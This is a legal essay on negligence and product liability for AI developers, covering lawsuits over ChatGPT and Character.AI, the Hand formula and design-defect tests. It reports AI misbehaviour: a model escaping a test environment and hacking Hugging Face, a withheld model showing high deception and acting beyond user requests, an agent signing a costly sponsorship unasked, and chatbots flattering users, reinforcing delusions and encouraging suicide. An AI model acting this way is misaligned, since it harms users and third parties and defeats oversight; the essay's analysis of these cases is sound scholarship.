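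Canada's Supreme Court has held that a bar owes care to road users whom a drunk customer may injure. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), it declined to extend that duty to the hosts of a private party, partly because bars can and are expected to monitor how much their customers drink, and because they profit from the drinking. An AI company that monitors its paying customers looks more like a bar than a party host.

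### Florida State University

A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of those killed, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court. As Rinkerman summarises the complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI*, she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and gave him information he used to plan the attack. She says OpenAI should have built a product that refused to take part in such conversations and alerted a human. Seven of her eight counts name OpenAI, including those for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and negligent entrustment. The entrustment count rests on OpenAI's ability to restrict or close the gunman's account. PBS reported that OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

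In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The first argument is about specific foreseeability, so under *McCain* it shouldn't by itself defeat the claim that ChatGPT created a general risk of violence. It is stronger against the entrustment and warning claims, which depend on what OpenAI knew or should have known about this user. Joshi answers in part that the company's software had the whole conversation and no adequate means of passing it to a person. The law is unsettled on whether a company "knows" what only its software has processed, and her case may depend on that question.

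Joshi has also filed a response to OpenAI's free speech defence. As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion. A survivor brought a separate federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

### Tumbler Ridge

The lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, test the duty to warn more directly, because OpenAI employees had read the shooter's conversations months earlier. OpenAI's safety system flagged her account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the shooter, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account after the first was closed, and OpenAI says it learned of the second only after the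 shooting (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened inside the company. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed there was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI has said that it concluded the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was ["deeply sorry"](Newsday)

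 that the company had not alerted the police about the account. An apology of that kind concedes that a warning would have been better, but it doesn't establish that the law required one.

The litigation has grown quickly. The parents of a wounded girl sued in British Columbia in March, and on 29 April the law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed seven suits in California for negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and unfair competition. Thirty more followed in September after mediation failed. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reported that the province's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from the talks. The province then sued too.

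OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, whose courts it called "best suited" to questions of local law and policy, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. On 18 November it asked the California court to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing in part that it had no duty to warn. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the duty California law places on psychotherapists and says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

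That reply is true but doesn't settle the matter. *Tarasoff* applied a general principle about special relationships. The California statute that now defines psychotherapists for this purpose mostly protects them, by limiting their liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and a company outside the statute doesn't get that protection. OpenAI has better support in *Nally*, where the court refused to treat untrained counsellors like professionals, and in *Thompson*, if the shooter's conversations identified no victim. The plaintiffs' best answer is that OpenAI did more than host a conversation, since its own reviewers allegedly studied the threat and judged it credible.

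No ruling on the duty had emerged by 5 December. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her order concerns public access to court records, but she described ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as a central issue. This suggests that the cases will cover what the chatbot said as well as OpenAI's silence.

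### The Adams estate

In August 2025 in Connecticut, a man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had spent months confirming the son's paranoid beliefs, including that his mother was part of a conspiracy against him.

If ChatGPT strengthened the son's delusion about Adams, OpenAI's own product increased the danger to her, as the radio contest did to the motorist in *Weirum*, so the estate's main theory doesn't depend on *Tarasoff*. Adams was a stranger to OpenAI but a foreseeable victim, since people with paranoid delusions often direct them at relatives. Her son's decision to kill her is still an obstacle, though more to establishing causation than duty.

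### Objections to a duty to warn

Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, predicted that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts if therapists had to report them. He also thought that therapists, who can't predict violence reliably, would protect themselves by having too many people committed to hospital. Some evidence supports him. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. State homicide rates change for many reasons, so the estimate should be treated with caution, but it is a serious reason not to assume that more reporting means less violence.

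The numbers are worse for a chatbot. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A filter that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 real attackers and about 100,000 harmless people. If the company reported everyone the filter flagged, roughly one report in a thousand would be right. The rest would include novelists, angry teenagers and people in crisis, for whom an unexpected police visit can be dangerous.

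A narrower duty avoids much of this. If human reviewers then cleared 99 per cent of the harmless people and kept 90 per cent of the attackers, about one in twelve of the remaining cases would involve an actual attacker. A duty could begin there, or at a stricter threshold. Reasonable care also doesn't always require calling the police. The plaintiffs in one of the Tumbler Ridge suits want an order requiring OpenAI to keep banned violent users off ChatGPT, which would intrude little on other users' conversations.

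The privacy objection is strongest against a duty to search for dangerous users, and weaker once a company has chosen to read conversations for its own purposes and its staff have found a threat. US law already lets communications providers disclose messages when they believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to. If the duty covered only what staff actually know, a company could escape it by not looking. In *Tarasoff*, the court addressed this by including what a therapist should have determined. Courts could do the same for developers, but they would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable, which would raise the privacy objection again.

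### People who lose only money

The account holders in the bank-hacking hypothetical suffered no injury or property damage, so they face the economic loss rule, under which courts generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. Cardozo gave the classic reason in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), where he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." The financial effects of a single accident can spread through a whole economy, far beyond the people it injures.

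The California Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas leak near Los Angeles had driven thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued over the customers they lost. The court rejected their claims because it saw no principled way to separate the businesses that should recover damages from the others that had suffered.

The same court made an exception in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), letting a restaurant sue a contractor whose delays had kept it from opening part of its premises, because the work was meant to benefit that restaurant in particular. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court went further in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), after criminals stole employees' data from a medical centre and used it to file false tax returns. The court held that the centre owed its employees a duty to protect the data it had collected, and that the economic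 loss rule didn't bar their claim.

The account holders can argue that Cardozo's fear doesn't apply to them, because each lost a fixed sum and the bank's records show who they are. But unlike the employees in *Dittman*, they never gave the developer anything to look after. A shop that lost sales while the bank's systems were down would have a much weaker claim and would probably lose under the gas leak decision. If a user lost money by following a chatbot's investment advice, courts would tend to leave that loss to the user's contract with the developer, which the developer wrote.

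## What reasonable care requires of a developer

When a developer owes a duty of care, a plaintiff injured by its model must still prove that the developer breached that duty, usually by persuading a jury that a reasonably careful company would have taken more care.

The plaintiffs in *Raine* allege that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day, and cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan quotes both claims from the parties' filings, and neither is a finding. To decide between them, a jury would need some idea of how much testing is enough.

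### The Hand formula

The test B < PL, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He said this depended on how likely the barge was to break loose, how much damage it would do, and how burdensome it was to keep someone aboard. Because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, he concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours.

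Under the Hand formula, a developer is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on a monitor that stops its AI agents when they start breaking into other people's computers. The monitor would cut the annual chance of an incident causing $500 million in losses from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. That reduces the expected loss by $4 million a year (0.8 per cent of $500 million), which is twice what the monitor costs, so leaving it out would be negligent.

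The answer depends heavily on the 1 per cent starting probability. The table changes only that probability, keeping the same cost, size of loss and assumption that the monitor prevents four incidents in five.

| Yearly chance without the monitor | Expected loss averted per year | Is it negligent to omit the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 million | Yes |
| 1% | $4 million | Yes |
| 0.5% | $2 million | Break-even |
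| 0.1% | $400,000 | No |

An expert for the plaintiff might put the risk at 1 per cent and an expert for the developer at 0.1 per cent. The jury would have little to help it choose between them, because nobody has figures comparable to carmakers' crashes per million miles for a kind of incident that has happened once or never.

If the possible loss is large enough, even a small reduction in risk justifies a lot of spending. Ramakrishnan imagines a catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in damage, and a developer that could spend an extra $150 million to lower its probability from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. The extra spending averts $800 million in expected losses, and would be worthwhile even if it lowered the probability by only 0.1 percentage points. But people are worst at estimating probabilities like these, so the formula's result is most clear-cut when it rests on the least reliable estimates.

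Jurors don't usually do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is still useful to lawyers because applying it requires the plaintiff to name a precaution and say what it would have cost.

### When every developer omits the same precaution

Courts treat industry custom much as they treat compliance with a statute, as evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. The developer could therefore be found negligent even if none of its competitors runs such a monitor either.

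The best-known authority is another of Hand's decisions, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a gale, and two of the barges sank. The tugs would have heard radio warnings of the storm if they had carried working receivers. Receivers cost little, but most tug owners didn't supply them. Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must have the final say on what care requires. He also noted that some tugs did have radios, so the court only had to say that the more careful owners were right.

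If one AI developer runs the monitor and the others don't, a plaintiff can point to that developer to show that the monitor is practical. If none of the leading developers run it, she can still win, but she has to prove through experts that it is practical, and the jury may wonder why nobody in the industry saw the need for it.

Industry custom may deserve less weight in AI than in older trades. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they race one another to release them, so they could all omit a precaution even if none of them had judged it worthless. Custom is also weaker evidence of reasonable care when the people at risk aren't customers and can't influence the company by taking their business elsewhere, as when an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account.

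Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, says that the law would expect anyone who builds models, paid or unpaid, to know the techniques that a reasonable developer knows, but not to use cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. A developer probably wouldn't have to use a monitoring method published last month, however well it performed in the paper.

### Ordinary or professional care

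Courts give custom much more weight when they judge doctors and lawyers. A doctor who follows an established practice in the profession has generally taken due care. This is true even if the practice belongs to a minority school whose methods other doctors reject.

Choi thinks this professional standard arguably suits AI developers better, because their practices are changing fast and differ between applications. He denies that it would amount to self-regulation, because experts would have to testify publicly about what developers do, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. In a longer article, *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi prefers strict liability while AI is new. Later, he would have courts apply the professional standard to work that experts disagree about and ordinary reasonable care to the rest. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship,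 also supports strict liability in the near term.

A professional standard is a problem because it would largely restore the defence that Hand rejected. If every leading developer omitted the monitor, the plaintiff would usually lose. Doctors have licences, years of supervised training and duties to their patients, whereas AI engineers need no licence and many of the people they endanger are not their clients.

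Even doctors can't always avoid liability by following custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held two eye specialists negligent for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test patients under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and she had lost much of her sight. Few courts have followed the decision, but its reasoning applies fairly well to AI development, which lacks medicine's safeguards.

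Choi himself gives a reason to think an ordinary care standard could work. Commercial AI systems rely on a fairly narrow set of methods, and the community that builds them is small, so experts may agree on more than software engineers generally do. Courts could start with ordinary care and defer to developers only where experts disagree.

### Evidence of carelessness

A jury doesn't have to understand how a model works internally to decide whether its developer was careless. Ramakrishnan compares this to cases about human error, which courts decide without explaining how the defendant's brain works. The jury needs evidence of what the company knew about the danger and what it could have done about it, which several kinds of document could help provide.

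- Risk assessments. A company whose own staff put the chance of an incident at 1 per cent will struggle to persuade a jury that it was 0.1 per cent.
- System cards. Developers publish these documents to describe how they tested a model and what they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI could cite this as candour, and a plaintiff could cite it to show that the company knew the limits of its tests.
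- Safety frameworks. If a developer skips a test that its own published policy calls for, a jury may infer carelessness. Courts generally don't treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, since this would punish companies for setting strict ones.
- Incident reports. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers can hardly say since then that such an escape is unforeseeable.
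- Rivals' precautions. OpenAI says it monitors everything that GPT-6 Astra and similar models do in internal use, including their written reasoning, and that a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards from training through to public release. Someone suing a different developer could use both documents to show what is feasible.

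Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use improvements that the defendant made after the injury to prove negligence, because otherwise companies might hesitate to fix their products. She can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. Courts generally don't apply the rule to precautions that other companies took.

Plaintiffs may see little of a developer's internal material before discovery. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to establish liability after an accident. They want developers to keep safety documentation modelled partly on practice in nuclear energy and aviation software. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts also treat a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its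 developers took. This could help when there is little documentation. But a system can have many safeguards and lack the one that would have prevented the harm, so the plaintiff would still have to identify the missing precaution.

### The decision to withhold a model

A company can also avoid the harm by not releasing the model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay. It added that the model had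 become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen security and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

These decisions make it hard for a leading developer to argue that competition forces it to release. But a rival that released a similar model would not necessarily be negligent, because OpenAI may have been more cautious than reasonable care requires. Waiting is also a greater burden for a start-up with one product than for a company that can sell an older model in the meantime.

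The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can hold developers liable for deciding to release a system. As Ramakrishnan describes his argument, courts in negligence cases look for a particular precaution that the defendant should have added. When a system behaves dangerously in a way that current science can't predict or prevent, there is no such precaution, so a developer that was otherwise careful would escape liability. Weil concludes that strict liability should apply.

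Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if a ground couldn't host cricket without substantial risk, cricket "should not be played there at all." Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended its model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks a developer that tried would risk punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

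He is right that the law allows such a claim, but his examples show how hard it would be to win. The court found the cricket club not liable because balls were so rarely hit out of the ground. A model that helps millions of people also differs from a drug that nobody should take. To find its release negligent, a jury would have to weigh all its benefits against all its risks, and a judge may decide that this is a job for legislators. The Restatement lets a court adopt a no-duty rule when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent.

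A plaintiff would do better to argue only that the developer should have delayed the release. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows what this argument could look like. The jury would compare releasing a particular version on a given date with keeping the older model on sale while engineers fixed the new one. The burden of waiting would then be the loss of a few months' use of the improvements, which is much easier to weigh than the value of the technology as a whole.

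### Tests as evidence against the company

A developer that tests its model thoroughly may give plaintiffs their best evidence against it. If a test shows that the model reinforces users' delusions and the company releases it unchanged, the test report proves that the company knew about the problem. In the best-known case about the Ford Pinto, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the plaintiffs used Ford's crash tests to show that it knew the car's fuel system was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

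Ramakrishnan thinks this gives AI companies a reason to test less and to avoid examining worrying results closely. Makers of many other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and disclose. He argues that American AI developers face no comparable requirements, and that it would be unwise to assume they are much more selfless than other manufacturers.

Negligence law gives developers some reason to run tests even when the results could be used against them. Courts judge a company by what a reasonable developer would have discovered, so failing to run a common test can itself be a breach of duty. Good records also help a careful company defend itself, as OpenAI's reliance on its testing in *Raine* suggests. But if a developer never ran the test, the plaintiff has to show what the test would have found and that the finding would have prevented her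 injury, which may be harder than producing a damaging report.

Strict liability wouldn't remove the problem, because evidence that a company knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that it could make matters worse. When a developer publishes its model's weights, victims of a cyberattack have more difficulty proving which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a jury might find this form of release careless, but strict liability carries no equivalent risk for the developer. He concludes that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check that developers are testing properly. The most serious objection to relying on negligence is that lawsuits would punish developers for knowing about risks that society depends on them to discover.

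### Making the standard more predictable

Reasonable care is hard to define while developers still disagree about good practice. The US standards agency, NIST, has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, but Choi points out that it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". NIST also acknowledges that experts don't agree on how to measure the risks reliably.

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains existing tort law to developers and policymakers and describes how developers might reduce their liability. No guide can make verdicts fully predictable, though, because a different jury decides each case. Two juries could disagree about whether six weeks of testing was enough, and a developer can't plan around that. A case is easier when a company ignored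 a specific warning from its own safety staff, because a jury doesn't need a settled industry norm to judge that. Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for lacking radios before the industry had agreed that tugs should carry them.

Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes a rule for the clearest cases. If a model malfunctions badly, for example by encouraging a child to kill himself, the plaintiff could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care. He suggests that a malfunction might mean conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or conduct that violates clear public expectations of safety. Courts already let juries infer negligence from accidents of a kind that rarely happen without it, and product liability has a comparable rule. The proposed rule would spare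 plaintiffs some expense, but it gives little guidance on subtler failures, such as mildly bad medical advice.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard based on the features of an AI agent. The agent should get the user's confirmation before it does anything irreversible, legally significant, expensive or likely to affect other people. It should show how certain it is and where its information came from. During long tasks, it should check that it is still doing what the user wanted. The company that controls the agent's logs should keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If the logs are missing, a court could presume that they would have counted against that company.

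Yao applies the standard to the case of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Asking him first would have been almost no burden, so failing to ask would probably be negligent under the Hand formula too. Some coding agents already ask before they run commands or change files. Yao objects that these checks respond to technical risks and may not stop an agent from signing a contract or publishing an accusation.

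Judges and juries could apply this standard fairly easily, because they can see whether an agent asked for confirmation without understanding its model. But developers might add the features and do nothing more. Users who see a confirmation box every few minutes soon click through it, and a user who wants to hack a bank will confirm. A court could treat the absence of these features as strong evidence of negligence, but when they are present, it should still ask whether they worked well enough for the risk the agent posed.

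## When an AI system is a defective product

In a product liability case, the court judges the product a developer sold rather than the developer's conduct, which it would judge in a negligence case. A plaintiff may therefore be able to win without proving which test the company skipped or what its staff knew. These rules apply only if the AI system is a product, and OpenAI doesn't accept that ChatGPT is one. In its filings in the California litigation, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

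### Products, services and ideas

Someone harmed by a service, such as surgery or tax advice, generally has to prove that the provider was careless, but someone harmed by a product can sue in strict liability. They can sue the retailer and sometimes the maker of a component, as well as the company whose brand is on the product. Under section 19 of the American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability, a product is tangible property that a business distributes commercially. Other things, such as electricity, qualify if they are distributed and used similarly enough to tangible property, but services do not.

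Software fits this definition awkwardly. A programmer who writes a payroll system for one client seems to provide a service, and if the system fails, the client usually loses money and sues under the contract. Software that conveys information raises a further problem, because courts have refused to treat ideas as products.

The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable. It reasoned that only the physical book was a product, not the information in it, and feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. The court distinguished earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass.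 It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut dismissed her product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content. Social media companies later made similar arguments with mixed results. A California judge held in *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) that Facebook was more like a service than a product. The federal judge overseeing the nationwide litigation over teenagers' use of social media considered separately whether each challenged function was a product, rather than classifying whole platforms.

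These cases support different answers for a chatbot. Suppose a user photographs a mushroom and the chatbot wrongly tells her it is edible. The developer would say that, like Putnam, it supplied information. But the user asked about a particular mushroom and relied on the answer as a pilot relies on a chart, so she has a fair argument that she was using a tool. The argument is stronger when an AI agent breaks into a bank account, since the account holder was not harmed by reading anything. The European Union has avoided this debate by passing a directive that expressly treats software as a product.

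### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first important American ruling on a chatbot concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app and become attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, which answered him as a romantic partner. His parents took away his phone, but he found a way to keep using the app. In his last exchange with the character, which Rinkerman reproduces from the court's opinion, he asked what would happen if he came home to it right away, and it urged him to do so. He died by suicide in February 2024.

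His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. Character Technologies replied that its app was a service and that product liability law did not cover intangible content. It also argued that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She agreed that courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products, and cited *Wilson*. But she also relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a driver for the ride-hailing company had hit the plaintiff. The Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim was about a defect in the app, not any idea it expressed. Conway reasoned that Setzer could have had the harmful conversations only because of the alleged defects in Character.AI's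 design. She therefore treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from those defects, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within the app. She was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what any character says, but harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters its users. The plaintiff can argue that training the model to please people was a design decision, and the developer can answer that the flattery consists entirely of words. One way to decide might be to ask whether the plaintiff can describe a safer version without listing the ideas it may not express. The plaintiff can do this by proposing a limit on conversation length or a setting that turns off the chatbot's memory, but would find it more difficult if the complaint were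 that the chatbot expressed a bleak view of life.

Garcia's claim against Google went ahead too. A component maker can be liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied the processors that ran it. She also alleged that the app's human-like language model led her son to read too much into its replies. Conway held that these allegations were enough, and also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, because Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed dangers in the model the app was built on.

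A developer that only sells access to its model faces less risk than Google did on those allegations. If the model works as intended and the customer builds a dangerous app with it, the plaintiff will struggle to show that the component was defective. The developer takes on more risk if it sends engineers to help a customer build a companion app for teenagers.

Lawyers have read the product ruling differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats it as rejecting the argument that AI tools fall outside product liability by definition. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it was still undecided whether the chatbot was a product when the claims went ahead. The more cautious reading is safer for predicting how another court will rule. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss under Florida law, so she made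 no finding on whether the app was defective or a safer design existed, and other judges don't have to follow her. She refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

### Manufacturing defects

Product liability law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like the rotten wood in MacPherson's wheel. Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, because the maker is liable even if it took every possible care.

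Software rarely has manufacturing defects. One car in a thousand may leave the factory with a cracked axle, but an AI model is normally the same for every user. There could be exceptions, such as a faulty installation that switches off a safety filter for some customers.

A plaintiff might also argue that a model departs from its intended design whenever it breaks the developer's published rules for its behaviour. If the rules forbid encouraging self-harm and the model encourages it, she would say the model is defective in the same way as a car with a cracked axle. I think courts are likely to resist this argument.

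 It would make developers strictly liable for almost every harmful mistake, and a developer could escape by publishing vaguer rules.

### Flattery under the two design tests

A design defect affects the whole product line, so it is the natural claim against a chatbot. In November 2025 the plaintiffs in seven California suits asked for their cases to be heard together with *Raine*. In their petition, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), they complained of ChatGPT's constant availability, its human mannerisms, its memory, which stored intimate details, and its "heightened sycophancy", meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

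Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Most people expect a chatbot to be polite and perhaps to praise their work too much, but they probably don't expect it to agree that their relatives are plotting against them. A jury could find a defect on that basis without hearing how engineers train a model.

OpenAI's best response would rely on *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which California's Supreme Court held that juries may use this test only when users know from everyday experience how safely the product should perform. A developer could argue that few people have a settled idea of how a language model should respond to someone who is losing touch with reality. But the court also said that ordinary drivers can expect a car not to explode at a stoplight, even if they know nothing about fuel systems. A chatbot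 that encourages a child to harm himself is much closer to that example than a chatbot that fails to notice subtle signs of mania.

A weakness of the test is that a chatbot design that flatters people becomes easier to defend as ordinary users learn from news coverage to expect flattery.

The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, usually by considering a safer alternative. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must prove that the maker could feasibly have used a reasonable alternative design at acceptable cost. California has required less of plaintiffs since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). They need only show that the design caused their injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court refused to require proof of an alternative design in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), which should help Joshi in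 her suit over the Florida State University shooting.

OpenAI's history suggests that a less flattering ChatGPT was feasible. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering, then began to reverse it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The update came two weeks after Adam Raine, the teenager in *Raine*, died, so it can't have contributed to his death. But the episode shows that developers can change how much a model flatters users, and that at least one less flattering version existed.

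The benefits are harder to assess. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less warm model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored access for paying customers. OpenAI could cite those objections as evidence that people value a warm chatbot, and the plaintiffs could cite them as evidence of the dependency they allege. A jury would have to decide how far a preference counts as a benefit if the product helped create it.

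A plaintiff doesn't need to identify the line of code that harmed her to show that a language model is defective, just as she wouldn't in a negligence case. Developers may also argue that the analysis fits language models badly because she can't identify that line. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei's observation that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But an alternative design could be different training data, an age check or the previous version, and experts can compare how often each version produces the dangerous behaviour.

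### What a safer design costs

The Chinese developer Moonshot offers an unusually clear example of how an alternative design can reduce a model's capabilities. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

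Suppose a criminal used another company's model, trained without such filtering, to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could cite Kimi to show that filtering is practical for a very capable model. The developer would point out that filtering doubled the share of test tasks Kimi failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and that security staff use many of the same skills as criminals to find flaws before criminals do.

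The hospital's bigger problem is that the filtered model was still very good at hacking. If the tasks in the test resembled real attacks, filtering would have stopped only about one in ten of the attacks that the unfiltered model could complete (9.5 divided by 90.5). To win under the Restatement, the hospital would need evidence that filtering or some other design would have stopped this attack. The choice of training data matters more for a model like Kimi, whose weights anyone can download, than for a hosted model, whose developer can also monitor users.

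### Warnings

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. A note under the chat window saying that the chatbot can make mistakes warns users about factual errors, but not about the risk that the chatbot will reinforce a delusion or that they will become dependent on it.

The plaintiff must show that a better warning would have made a difference. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, and Conway found this enough for the claim to proceed. The argument works well for parents, who can act on a warning even when the child would ignore it, but less well for an adult who already believes that only the chatbot understands him.

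Developers can't rely on warnings alone. Under the Restatement, a warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the maker could reasonably have removed the danger, partly because people skip or forget warnings.

### Duties after release

Courts normally judge a product as it was when the maker sold it. A ladder's maker loses control of it once it is sold, and may not know who owns it ten years later. The Restatement therefore requires a warning after the sale only when a reasonable seller would give one. The court considers whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people in danger and reach them effectively, whether they are unlikely to know of the risk already, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. Sellers have no general duty to recall a product unless the government orders it, but a seller that voluntarily starts a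 recall must carry it out with care.

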